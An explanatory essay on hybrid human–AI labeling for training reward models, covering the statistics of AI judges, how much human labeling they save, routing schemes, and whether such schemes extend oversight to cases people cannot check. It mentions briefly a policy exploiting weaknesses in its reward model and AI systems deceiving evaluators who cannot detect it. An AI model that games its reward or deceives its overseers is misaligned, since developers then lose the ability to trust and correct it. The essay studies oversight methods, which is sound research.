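# Whether hybrid human–AI labeling extends oversight or only cuts its cost

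## What hybrid labeling is, and what extending oversight would mean

Hybrid labeling produces training data for AI systems by combining many judgments from another AI model with a few from people. Developers train large language models partly on judgments of what the models write, such as whether an answer is good or which of two answers is better. People used to supply nearly all of these judgments. Language models can also supply them, for far less money, and since about 2022 developers have used models for a growing share.

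Supporters say the human labels keep the AI labels accurate, so supervision can grow along with the systems it supervises. Critics say people can check only the cases they are able to judge, and that the AI model's mistakes on harder cases enter training unnoticed. Which description fits depends on the scheme and on the meaning of "oversight", which researchers in this field use in two ways.

### From labels to a reward model

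The policy is the system being trained. It responds to prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores can come from people's comparisons of candidate answers. People could instead write ideal answers for the policy to copy, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing a good one from scratch. Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's preferences. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

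A record like this, with one prompt, two responses and a winner, is called a pairwise label. It is a human label if a person picked the winner and an AI label if a language model did. A language model used this way is called an AI judge.

A reward model turns a pile of such labels into a score for any response, including responses that nobody has compared. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, r. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

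P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win with probability 50%. A response that leads by one point wins with probability 73%, by two points 88%, and by three points 95%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

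Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labels in the dataset more probable. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is largest when the loser's score is far above the winner's. Suppose the reward model scores response a two points above response b. If the label also favors a, the loss is about 0.13. If the label favors b, the loss is about 2.1, and the next update lowers a's score and raises b's.

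A reward model is trained to fit labels, and its loss does not depend on who gave a label or whether the label was correct. The ground truth for a case is the correct verdict, whether or not anyone knows it. The model matches ground truth only as closely as the labels do.

The scores then train the policy. The usual objective is the average score of the policy's responses, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and get no better at the task. All the labelers' judgments reach the policy through the reward model, and Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress in *CleanRM* that any error in it passes directly into the policy's training. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the labels themselves,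 but the question about the labels remains the same.

### How AI labels came in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested how far they could cut that number. They wrote 16 short principles and asked a language model multiple-choice questions about which of two responses to a conversation better fit a principle drawn at random. This produced 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness. The team added 135,296 human labels for helpfulness and used both sets to train a single reward model, which they called a hybrid.

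In that first hybrid, people labeled only helpfulness and the AI labeled only harmlessness, so the human labels could not have corrected the AI labels. Bai and colleagues note that they could have mixed both kinds of label for both qualities, but kept them separate to demonstrate the technique. Once the assistants were trained, crowdworkers compared them and preferred the new one to assistants trained on human labels for harm.

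That left open how AI labels compare with human labels for the same task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared them in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first posted in 2023). (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained one reward model on labels from Google's PaLM 2 and another on human labels, then used each to train a policy. On summaries, human evaluators preferred the AI-labeled policy to a common baseline 71% of the time and the human-labeled one 73%, and they split evenly when comparing the two directly. On harmless dialogue, 88% of the AI-labeled policy's responses were harmless, against 76% of the human-labeled policy's. AI labels also cost less than a tenth as much. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone, though the team thought other set-ups might.

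Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe pipelines in which AI produces most of the labels. Pan and colleagues name GPT-6, Claude 5 and GLM-5 among the models whose later training still relies on RLHF, and they count imperfect AI judges among the ordinary sources of error in RLHF data. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that many systems keep some human supervision "to anchor quality", because a biased or overconfident AI judge can distort what the policy learns to aim for. Developers can do without human or AI judges when a program can check the result, as with unit tests or the answer to a mathematics problem, so hybrid labeling is used for tasks that a program can't check.

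A pipeline from the Chinese company Skywork shows how the labor can be divided. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from 40 million pairs of responses, mostly with labels of doubtful quality. In the first stage, which ran for eight rounds and gathered about a million pairs, annotators produced carefully verified "gold" labels and language models produced "silver" ones. After each round, the team checked which gold pairs the current reward model got wrong, fetched similar pairs from the unverified pool, and sent those to the AI judges. The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without human review. Software kept or relabeled each pair depending on whether its label agreed with the AI judges and with reward models from the first stage, one of them trained only on gold labels. About 26 million pairs remained.

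### Five uses for a small human set

The Skywork pipeline used its human labels for several purposes at once. In hybrid schemes generally, the small set of human-labeled cases (the human set) has five uses: as training data, as examples in the judge's prompt, to estimate the judge's error rate, as the cases routed to humans, and as a held-out test.

Adding the human labels to the training data is the simplest form of hybrid labeling, and probably the weakest. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) warns that mixing a few human comparisons into many AI labels does not generally correct the AI judge's biases and can reinforce them. This is unsurprising because the loss is an average over pairs, so 1,000 human labels in a set of 100,000 carry one percent of the weight.

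Human labels can be more useful when they are included in the AI judge's prompt. For each pair to be labeled, the Skywork pipeline looked up similar gold pairs and added them to the judges' prompts as worked examples. In a test on the first round, this raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.9 points over plain AI labeling, which had gained only 0.1.

Estimating the judge's error rate takes more mathematics. Xia and colleagues have the AI judge label the human-labeled set too, then compute the training loss on that set once with the AI labels and once with the human ones. The difference estimates how far the judge's bias distorts the loss, and they subtract it from the loss on the larger AI-labeled set. If the human-labeled responses came from a different source, they also reweight those responses to resemble the larger set.

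Pan and colleagues correct the judge's verdicts case by case. Suppose that on some kind of output the judge calls a good response bad 10% of the time and a bad response good 20% of the time. Their correction replaces the verdict "good", normally 1, with (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.2), about 1.14, and the verdict "bad", normally 0, with −0.2/0.7, about −0.29. On average, good responses then score exactly 1 and bad ones exactly 0. The correction requires both error rates, which cannot in general be estimated from noisy labels alone. This is the formal reason for having a human-labeled set. The method infers the rates for an unchecked case from similar cases with clean labels. It also assumes that the two error rates sum to less than one on every case. A judge that approves every patch, whether or not it has a certain flaw, breaks that assumption, because its verdict carries no information about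 the flaw.

Routing means deciding for each case whether to use the human or the AI label. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, accept the AI judge's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to people. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) allows for schemes that reserve difficult cases for clinicians, provided that random audits include cases the AI labeled and the developer records where each label came from. Without such audits, nobody checks the cases where the judge is confident but wrong.

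The last use is as a held-out test. The developer keeps some human labels out of training and scores the judge or the reward model against them, which doesn't change any labels. Skywork picked its best reward model in each round this way.

All five uses rest on the human labels being right. That restricts them to checkable cases, meaning cases that the available people judge reliably with the time and tools they have. Checkability is a matter of degree, and the Skywork team measured how much tools matter. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their work raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. With guidelines for each case, a search engine and AI assistants at hand, the gain was 3.2. (The team still counts this as human annotation, since the annotator makes the final call.)

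### Two meanings of scalable oversight

Researchers often present AI labels as a form of scalable oversight. The phrase goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used it for the problem of supervising a system when people don't have time to evaluate all its work. Their example was a robot that cleans an office. The real standard is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. The user is able to judge the work but won't spend that long on every training run. The paper's main proposal was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on a small fraction of attempts but has to do well on all of them. Hybrid labeling is a closely related method in which an AI judge supplies the rewards that people didn't have time to give.

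*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) explicitly keeps to this meaning, treating scalable oversight as the problem of making high-quality supervision cheaper.

The other meaning concerns ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Spending more on annotators does not solve this problem. If no available annotator can tell a sound proof from a subtly broken one, hiring more of them only produces more unreliable labels.

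The literature shifts between the budget meaning and the ability meaning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls semi-supervised learning a first step towards scalable oversight, then says that with sufficiently advanced AI the issue becomes safety rather than human effort, because people will no longer be able to tell whether the system is deceiving them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with the problem of supervising systems more capable than their evaluators, though that was not the 2016 paper's main concern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and adds that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. That claim makes sense only under the ability meaning, since AI labels are routine in October 2026, when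 it was written.

Google DeepMind's researchers now use the term "amplified oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues explain in a footnote, "scalable oversight" can also refer to covering a large number of inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines amplified oversight as feedback on an output that is as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. Reproducing ordinary human labels at lower cost falls well short of that standard.

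"Extending oversight" here means getting trustworthy labels for cases where human labels alone would be unreliable, however much was spent on them.

### The claim and the objection

Bai and colleagues argued early that AI can extend human oversight, an idea they called "scaling supervision". AI systems already match or exceed people at some tasks and will do so at more, so people need help supervising them. An AI judge can provide that help if its capability grows in proportion to that of the system it judges and it stays aligned with what its developers intend. Bai and colleagues had some evidence for the first condition, since larger models were clearly better at identifying harmful responses. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) likewise lists feedback from powerful models as one of two feasible routes to overseeing systems beyond human ability.

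The human set is supposed to secure the second condition. An AI judge's errors tend to be systematic. For example, it may favor longer answers or whichever answer comes first. A modest sample of human labels can measure such errors so that they can be subtracted. Xia and colleagues support this step with proofs and experiments. With their correction, a small human set plus many AI labels brought performance close to that of a policy trained entirely on human labels. If that carried over to hard tasks, the judge, and with it the supervision, could keep up with the policy as it improves while the human workload stayed small. Supporters can add routing, which sends human labelers the cases where the judge's confidence is lowest.

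The objection starts from people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) classes this among the problems of RLHF that better engineering could not fix. It cites a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, and summarizing a text is not even a hard task. On hard tasks, Casper and colleagues expect human feedback to be biased in unknown ways, which makes it difficult to model and so to correct.

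In hybrid labeling, people can reliably label only the cases they can check, so every correction, prompt example and test score that a developer draws from those labels describes the judge's behavior on checkable cases. If the judge is consistently wrong in one direction on a class of cases that people can't check, and doesn't flag them as low-confidence, no reliable human label will contradict it and the reward model will learn the error. This can happen even with a good judge, if its errors on hard cases differ from its errors on easy ones.

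Some of the people who work on hybrid schemes share the worry. Shah and colleagues list combining human and AI ratings as a promising way to improve oversight. But some methods use human-supplied ground truth to train detectors of a model's hidden knowledge, and Shah and colleagues write that nobody knows how well these methods will generalize to questions too difficult for people. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, posted a summary of their approach online, and a reader replied that treating humans as accurate by definition is convenient on easy problems but breaks down on hard ones.

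That comment points to a distinction the two camps often leave unstated. In the framework of Xia and colleagues, the target is human preference, so a human label is correct more or less by definition, and a method that recovers human labels has recovered everything there is to recover. This is reasonable for a good deal of ordinary work. Whether a practical or a consoling reply to an upset user is better, for example, depends only on which people prefer, perhaps on reflection. But when the task is to judge whether a piece of code contains a security hole, a human label is only evidence, and sometimes poor evidence. The objection therefore has little force for tasks of taste. For tasks of fact, its force depends on whether the judge's errors on checkable cases resemble its errors on the rest. The proofs mentioned so far do not settle that, since they assume human labels are accurate.

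### Three possible results

A hybrid scheme that works can have worked in three different ways:

1. It delivers the same labels for less money.
2. It delivers better labels on cases that people judge imperfectly.
3. It delivers trustworthy labels on cases that people cannot judge.

Only (3) extends oversight in the full sense. The second improves quality, and usually requires complementarity, meaning that human and AI judgments together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. The first saves money, which can be worth a great deal but doesn't show whether oversight can handle harder cases.

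The first result differs from the other two in whether AI labels would still add anything if human labels were free. "Free" here means as many labels as one likes from the same people, with the same time and tools. If the AI labels would add nothing, the scheme only saved money.

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones, so hybrid labeling did not extend oversight on their tasks with their set-up. Mallen and Belrose priced weak labels from a small model at a tenth of the price of good labels, then searched for the best mix at each budget. A mix of the two worked best at middling budgets. At the largest budget, enough for about four thousand good labels, every fine-tuning method they compared did best with no weak labels. However, their weak labels came from a model less capable than the one being trained, and a strong AI judge might give different results. Xia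 and colleagues measure success by closeness to a policy trained entirely on human labels, so their results can only show a saving. Jain and colleagues report that people and AI together checked facts more accurately than either did alone, which belongs under (2).

The same holds for a trial that *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes for developers who say AI labels can replace clinicians' labels. They would train two models with the same base model, cases, number of labels, methods and computing power. One would learn from AI labels and the other from labels that clinicians wrote or independent reviewers settled. To pass, the AI-labeled model could be worse by no more than a clinically justified margin. No published study of a judge-trained clinical model has yet reported a prospective comparison of this kind with measures independent of the judge. The trial would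 be a good test of (1), but it could not show (3) because the clinicians' labels serve as the standard.

### Sandwiching

Result (3) is hard to measure, because if people cannot judge a case, it is unclear who could confirm that its label is right. The usual solution is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues turned into an experimental design. Researchers pick tasks on which specialists succeed but the AI model and unaided non-specialists fail. The non-specialists then use the method under study to try to get correct answers from the model. The specialists take no part until the end, when their answers serve as ground truth. The name refers to the model's position between the two groups, since it is more capable than the non-specialists in some respects but less reliable than the specialists.

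In the first trial, participants simply chatted with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than either the model alone or they themselves had done unaided. Bowman and colleagues read this as an encouraging sign that the problem can be studied with existing models.

Those participants used the assistant to reach their own judgments, whereas in hybrid labeling people label a few cases and leave the rest to an AI judge. But the design is easy to adapt. Non-specialists label the human set, the AI judge labels everything, and the scheme being tested combines the labels. Specialists then score the result, with a separate score for the cases the non-specialists could not handle. A scheme that does well on those cases has extended oversight beyond the people who supplied its labels.

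In sandwiching, oversight has not gone beyond human ability, since the specialists could judge every case. Shah and colleagues discuss a related difficulty with experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Researchers imitate the future gap between people and AI by withholding information from the judge or using a less capable model as the judge, and these gaps may not resemble the real one. Sandwiching has the same weakness, so anyone who applies its results to superhuman systems has to argue that they carry over.

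### An example with numbers

A hypothetical company is training a coding model and has 100,000 pairs of code patches, each offering two fixes for the same bug. It wants to know which patch in each pair is better. About 80,000 of the pairs are checkable, meaning that the company's reviewers can reliably see the difference in the time they have. For example, one patch might break a feature or leave the bug in place. In the other 20,000, the difference is something like a subtle security flaw or a fault that appears only under heavy load, and hiring more reviewers would not make their verdicts reliable.

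The AI judge labels all 100,000. It is right on 92% of the checkable pairs and on 55% of the others.

| Pairs | Number | Judge is right | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 80,000 | 92% | 73,600 | 6,400 |
| Not checkable | 20,000 | 55% | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 84.6% | 84,600 | 15,400 |

The company does not have this table. It can estimate the 92% by having reviewers label a sample of checkable pairs. It cannot estimate the 55% this way, because its reviewers cannot judge the other 20,000 pairs, so it cannot calculate the 84.6% either. Those 20,000 pairs, where accuracy is little better than chance, contain more than half of the wrong labels (9,000 of 15,400).

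If the judge replaces reviewers on the 80,000 pairs with acceptable accuracy, the company saves money. If reviewers and the judge together get more of those pairs right than either would alone, the labels improve. Extending oversight would mean raising the 55% and having good reason to believe it had risen. To test this, the company could bring in a few security engineers who already know where the flaws are, and withhold their answers until the labels are final.

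## How much human labeling the AI labels save

The hypothetical company could free most of its reviewers' time if the AI judge took over the 80,000 checkable pairs. How many human labels it would still need depends on what the labels are for. If the company only wants an average, such as the share of the policy's patches that are good, an exact formula gives the saving, which is usually modest. For training a reward model there are only experiments, some of which report much larger savings.

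### Estimating a policy's score

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a policy's outputs are good. The developer could have people grade a random sample of n outputs, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and average the grades. An AI judge can grade a much larger number, N, at little cost. But the judge passes some bad outputs and fails some good ones, so its average is off by an unknown amount, and grading more outputs does not shrink that error.

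Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to measure the error and remove it. The AI judge grades the n human-labeled outputs as well as the N others, and the developer computes:

estimate = (average AI score on the N outputs) + (average of human score minus AI score on the n outputs)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples. If θ is the true average and μ is the judge's average over all the policy's outputs, the first term averages out to μ and the second to θ − μ, so their sum averages out to θ. Since μ cancels, this holds however inaccurate the judge is. The human-labeled set must be a random sample of the policy's outputs, because otherwise the second term measures the judge's error on a different population.

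An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Write h for the human score of an output and a for its AI score. The variance of the estimate is then

Var(a)/N + Var(h − a)/n

With enough AI labels, the first term nearly disappears, but only more human labels can shrink the second. The human labels alone would give a variance of Var(h)/n, so the judge helps only if the gap h − a varies less than h does, which may not be true for a mediocre judge.

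The usual remedy is to give the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = (average human score on the n outputs) + λ × (average AI score on the N outputs − average AI score on the n outputs)

The bracket shows whether the human set happens to contain outputs that the judge rates higher or lower than usual, and the estimate adjusts for that luck. Setting λ to 1 gives back the earlier formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When N is very large, the variance is

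[Var(h) − 2λ Cov(h, a) + λ² Var(a)]/n

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(h, a)/Var(a), where it equals (1 − ρ²) Var(h)/n and ρ is the correlation between the AI scores and the true scores. With the AI judge, n human labels are as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels without it, so the saving factor is 1/(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, 0.7 gives about 2, and a tenfold saving takes a correlation of about 0.95. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides a way to calculate how many human reviews a study needs, given how well AI ratings predict human ones.

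A more sophisticated formula will not save much more human labeling. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when scores are either good or bad and the sample is random, no unbiased estimator based on the scores alone is more precise than the weighted one. A developer who accepts a slightly biased estimate can do somewhat better. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces the variance further by assuming limits on the judge's error rates.

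### An example with a decent judge

Take a policy whose outputs are good 80% of the time, and a judge that is right on 85% of the good outputs and 60% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Bad outputs | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| All | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The raw AI score is 0.76, four points below the true score of 0.80. The covariance between the AI and true scores is 0.68 − 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.072, and their variances are 0.1824 and 0.16. The squared correlation, ρ², is therefore 0.072²/(0.1824 × 0.16), or about 0.18, and the saving factor is about 1.216. With unlimited free AI labels, 1,000 human labels give the same precision as about 1,216 human labels alone. The 95% margin of error shrinks from 2.5 points to 2.2.

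The best weight for this judge is about 0.39. Leaving the weight at 1 would be worse than ignoring the judge, because the 1,000 human labels would then be only as useful as about 806 labels used alone.

### The factor-two limit

The judge in the example agrees with the ground truth on 80% of outputs, which is also the policy's score. Dorner and colleagues proved that whenever a judge's agreement with the truth is at least one half and no higher than the policy's score, ρ² is at most one half. The saving factor is therefore at most 2, however many AI labels the developer adds.

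A judge that passed every output would be right as often as the policy is, so the theorem covers any judge that is no more accurate than that. When a judge covered by the theorem fails an output, it is right at most half the time. In the example, 120 of the 240 failed outputs were good. Even a judge with 93% agreement meets the condition if the policy is right 95% of the time. The condition normally holds when judging a task is about as hard as doing it and a developer's newest policy is better than any available judge.

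Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two benchmarks. For MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, they replaced the answer key with a judge model's answers. The saving factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers, GPT-4 as the judge came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of definite verdicts improved the savings on MMLU, but not past 2 when the judged model was stronger than the judge. Dorner and colleagues also reviewed earlier applications by other teams, in which the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%.

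The ceiling rises as the judge becomes more accurate than the policy. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the policy, it can reduce the human labels needed by at most a factor of 8. The actual saving can be smaller. In the example, a judge that was right on 95% of both good and bad outputs would save a factor of about 3.7. The main exception that Dorner and colleagues allow is therefore a task on which checking is much easier than doing, though they also mention tasks with plenty of data for training a specialized evaluator. Using a panel of judges gives limited extra help because judges share many of their errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges together recovered the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four human labels per item.

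AI judges have improved a lot since 2024, but so have the models they score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compared seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Corrected AI scoring did not give a more precise result than human labels alone with any of the seven, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough for corrected scoring to be more precise than human labels alone.

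Their method accounts for part of the disappointing result. It corrects for the judge's two error rates, much as Pan and colleagues do, and it still works when the human set contains a different share of good outputs. But Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it is less precise in large samples than prediction-powered inference. In the worked example, 1,000 human labels with this method would give about as much precision as 216.

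### High agreement does not rule out a large bias

Developers often justify an AI judge by how often it agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues showed that agreement guarantees little. A judge with 85% agreement can be off by 15 points in either direction on a policy's average score, because all its mistakes may push the score the same way. For example, it might pass every good output and also some bad ones. If it scores one policy 15 points too high and another 15 points too low, it can reverse a true difference of almost 30 points. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so agreement alone would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order.

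An AI judge does worst when the policies it scores are better than it is. Suppose the task consists of yes-or-no questions, and every policy correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. The policies then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where each correct answer lowers a policy's score by a point, so the judge ranks them in exactly reverse order. Real cases are milder. When Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

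High agreement does not guarantee a saving either. Suppose 90% of a policy's outputs are good, and a judge passes 90% of all outputs at random. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time, and its average score is right. But its verdicts give no information about which outputs are good, so ρ is zero and the developer needs as many human labels as before.

These biases also limit how safely a developer can reuse one set of human labels to score a policy after every round of training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this kind of reuse on pairs of models. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the share of correct answers it passed exceeded the share of wrong answers it passed by 38 percentage points for one model but only 9 for the other. Applying the judge's error rates on one model to both could produce a confident estimate that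 the worse model was better. Some of the saving is therefore lost, because the developer needs human labels for each model at least until it is clear that the judge's error rates are similar across all of them.

### Training a reward model

The factor-two theorem applies to estimating a score, so it doesn't limit the savings in training a reward model. An estimate of an average has to be accurate to within a point or two, and a small uncorrected bias can ruin it. A reward model learns from labels on individual cases, and it starts from a language model that already has some ability at the task. Fairly inaccurate labels can therefore still improve it, as long as their errors are scattered and largely cancel out.

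Mallen and Belrose did not train reward models when they compared mixes of weak and good labels, but their task was similar: they taught Llama-3 8B to classify answers as right or wrong, on standard tests of reading, science and common sense. Good labels cost a notional $1 and weak ones, from a model with a sixteenth as many parameters, 10 cents. The model trained on the weak labels first and then on the good ones. With two worked examples in each prompt, which helped at most budgets, the best mixes were:

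| Budget | Weak labels in the best mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 88% |

Weak labels are worth buying until the model has learned what it can from them. After that, the money is better spent on good labels. The marginal price of 10 cents per weak label excludes the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak labeler, which at $1 each would have cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. Larger models also needed fewer good labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on MMLU after training on only ten, so weak labels could add very little.

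Correcting the AI labels can save more human labeling than just adding human labels to them. Xia and colleagues correct the training loss using a method closely related to prediction-powered inference. In experiments on generating text with a given sentiment, summarization and short dialogues, this worked better than mixing human and AI labels without the correction. *DeDPO* (2026) applied a similar correction to image generators, which then matched or beat generators trained entirely on human labels.

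### Sending only some cases to people

A router decides which response pairs go to people and which go to an AI, with the aim of using human labels where they help most. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a router called HyPER. They collected MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 response pairs, each labeled by both humans and GPT-4, and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two kinds of label. They fitted a formula that predicts a reward model's benchmark score from the kinds of pairs that went to people, such as pairs with long prompts or with similar responses. Developers can use the formula to compare many mixtures without training a reward model on each one.

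Reward models trained on the best mixture of human and AI labels scored 7–13% better on RewardBench, a standard test, than those trained on either alone. *Hybrid preferences*, a summary by Miranda (2024) for the Allen Institute for AI, reports that about 37% human labels were enough to beat an entirely human-labeled version of the MultiPref dataset. The mixture did more than save money, since no quantity of human labels alone within that dataset did as well. But the formula had been trained to predict RewardBench scores. In a different test, where the reward model picks the best of several responses, the advantage was 2–3%, which is probably a better guide to what a developer would gain.

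HyPER also found that pairs of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern gained most from human labels. Miranda suggests this may be because simple pairs don't need a person, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI judge. If so, a good router sends the middle of the range to people and leaves the hardest cases with AI labels, because nothing better is available.

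*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) routes cases among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a human expert. A score measures the fast model's uncertainty about each case. The fast model's label stands if the score is below a lower threshold, the reasoning model decides if it is between the lower and upper thresholds, and the expert decides if it is above the upper one. The method checks a sample of cases against correct labels, then picks the thresholds that make labeling cheapest while keeping the average error rate, with 95% confidence, at or below a limit such as 5%.

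On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, HyPAC saved 78.51% compared with having experts label everything, with an error rate of 4%. Across the five benchmarks, the saving ranged from 46% to 86%. Savings this large do not conflict with the factor-two theorem, because the theorem is about estimates with no bias, whereas HyPAC is allowed to get 5% of labels wrong. Zeng and colleagues measured the savings in tokens, the units of text that a model produces, rather than in money. They counted each case an expert labeled as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer they allowed a model to write, and a different figure would give a different saving. The 5% limit applies to the average error rate, so all the errors could fall on one kind of case.

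### The Skywork pipeline in detail

The largest of these schemes is the Skywork pipeline, which uses gold labels from people and silver labels from AI judges. Liu and colleagues at Skywork drew the pairs from more than 40 public sources and began with a seed set of 80,000. For each pair, a language model described the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Annotators corrected these descriptions and gave the gold labels.

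In each round, the pipeline retrieved up to eight similar pairs for AI labeling for every gold pair the reward model got wrong. It retrieved fewer for pairs the model got right, such as four when the model was 60% confident and one when it was 90% confident. Several language models judged each new pair repeatedly, and the pipeline combined their votes into a silver label. In the second stage, only pairs whose existing label conflicted with the best reward model went to the AI judges. About 5 million pairs needed no new labeling because their labels matched both the reward model trained on gold pairs and at least one other check.

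The roughly one million pairs from the first stage include both gold and silver pairs, so people verified at most about 4% of the final 26 million. The largest reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, almost nine times as large.

Most of the measured improvement came from the human labels. In a test on the first round, filtering the new pairs with human labels raised the average score by 2.3 points over the seed model, while filtering with AI labels alone raised it by 0.1. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not beat the seed model. Liu and colleagues conclude that their success "relies heavily on human annotation", though cost kept them from using the strongest reasoning models of 2025 as large-scale judges. Today's models are better judges than those, so the gap between human and AI labels may well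 have narrowed.

### Who supplied the answers

A study of labeling can only report that labels were good if somebody knows the correct ones. In the four main training and routing studies, the correct answers came from these sources:

| Study | Source of the correct answers | Result it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and Belrose | Answer keys of standard language tests | (1) same labels for less money |
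| Miranda and colleagues | RewardBench pairs, partly machine-built and then checked by hand | (2) better labels on cases people judge imperfectly |
| Liu and colleagues (Skywork) | Users' votes, answer keys, and GPT-4 ratings that people verified | (1), possibly (2) |
| Zeng and colleagues | Answer keys, which also stood in for the human expert | (1) |

No person labeled anything in the HyPAC experiments. The "expert" was the answer key, which was never wrong, so the experiments could not include cases that experts misjudge. RewardBench has a different weakness. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that an increase in RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably come with better scores on newer benchmarks.

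Benchmarks with known answers can show results (1) and (2), but even difficult ones cannot by themselves show (3), trustworthy labels on cases that people cannot judge. Showing (3) requires a separate score for the cases that the scheme's own human labelers get wrong, as in sandwiching. The results above are averages over all cases, so a scheme could achieve any of them by doing well on the majority of cases that people can check and no better than before on the rest.

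### Spending the savings on hard cases

Supporters reasonably reply that money saved on easy cases can pay for expert time on hard ones, so more hard cases can be checked. Mallen and Belrose have this use in mind, giving the example of code with subtle security holes, where a single reliable label may be extremely expensive. Buying a mix of labels worked well at their middling budgets, which gives the idea some support.

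Suppose the hypothetical company pays $4 for a reviewer's label, 5 cents for an AI label, and $150 for a security engineer's verdict on a hard pair. Having reviewers label all 80,000 checkable pairs would cost $320,000. Having the AI judge label them, with reviewers checking a random 4,000, would cost $20,000. The $300,000 saved would pay for engineers' verdicts on 2,000 of the 20,000 hard pairs.

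If the engineers are always right, accuracy on the hard pairs rises only from 55% to 59.5%. Their labels are more valuable as a way to measure the judge's accuracy. If the company picks the 2,000 pairs at random from the hard ones, it learns that the judge is right on about 55% of the hard pairs, give or take two points, which it had no way of knowing before.

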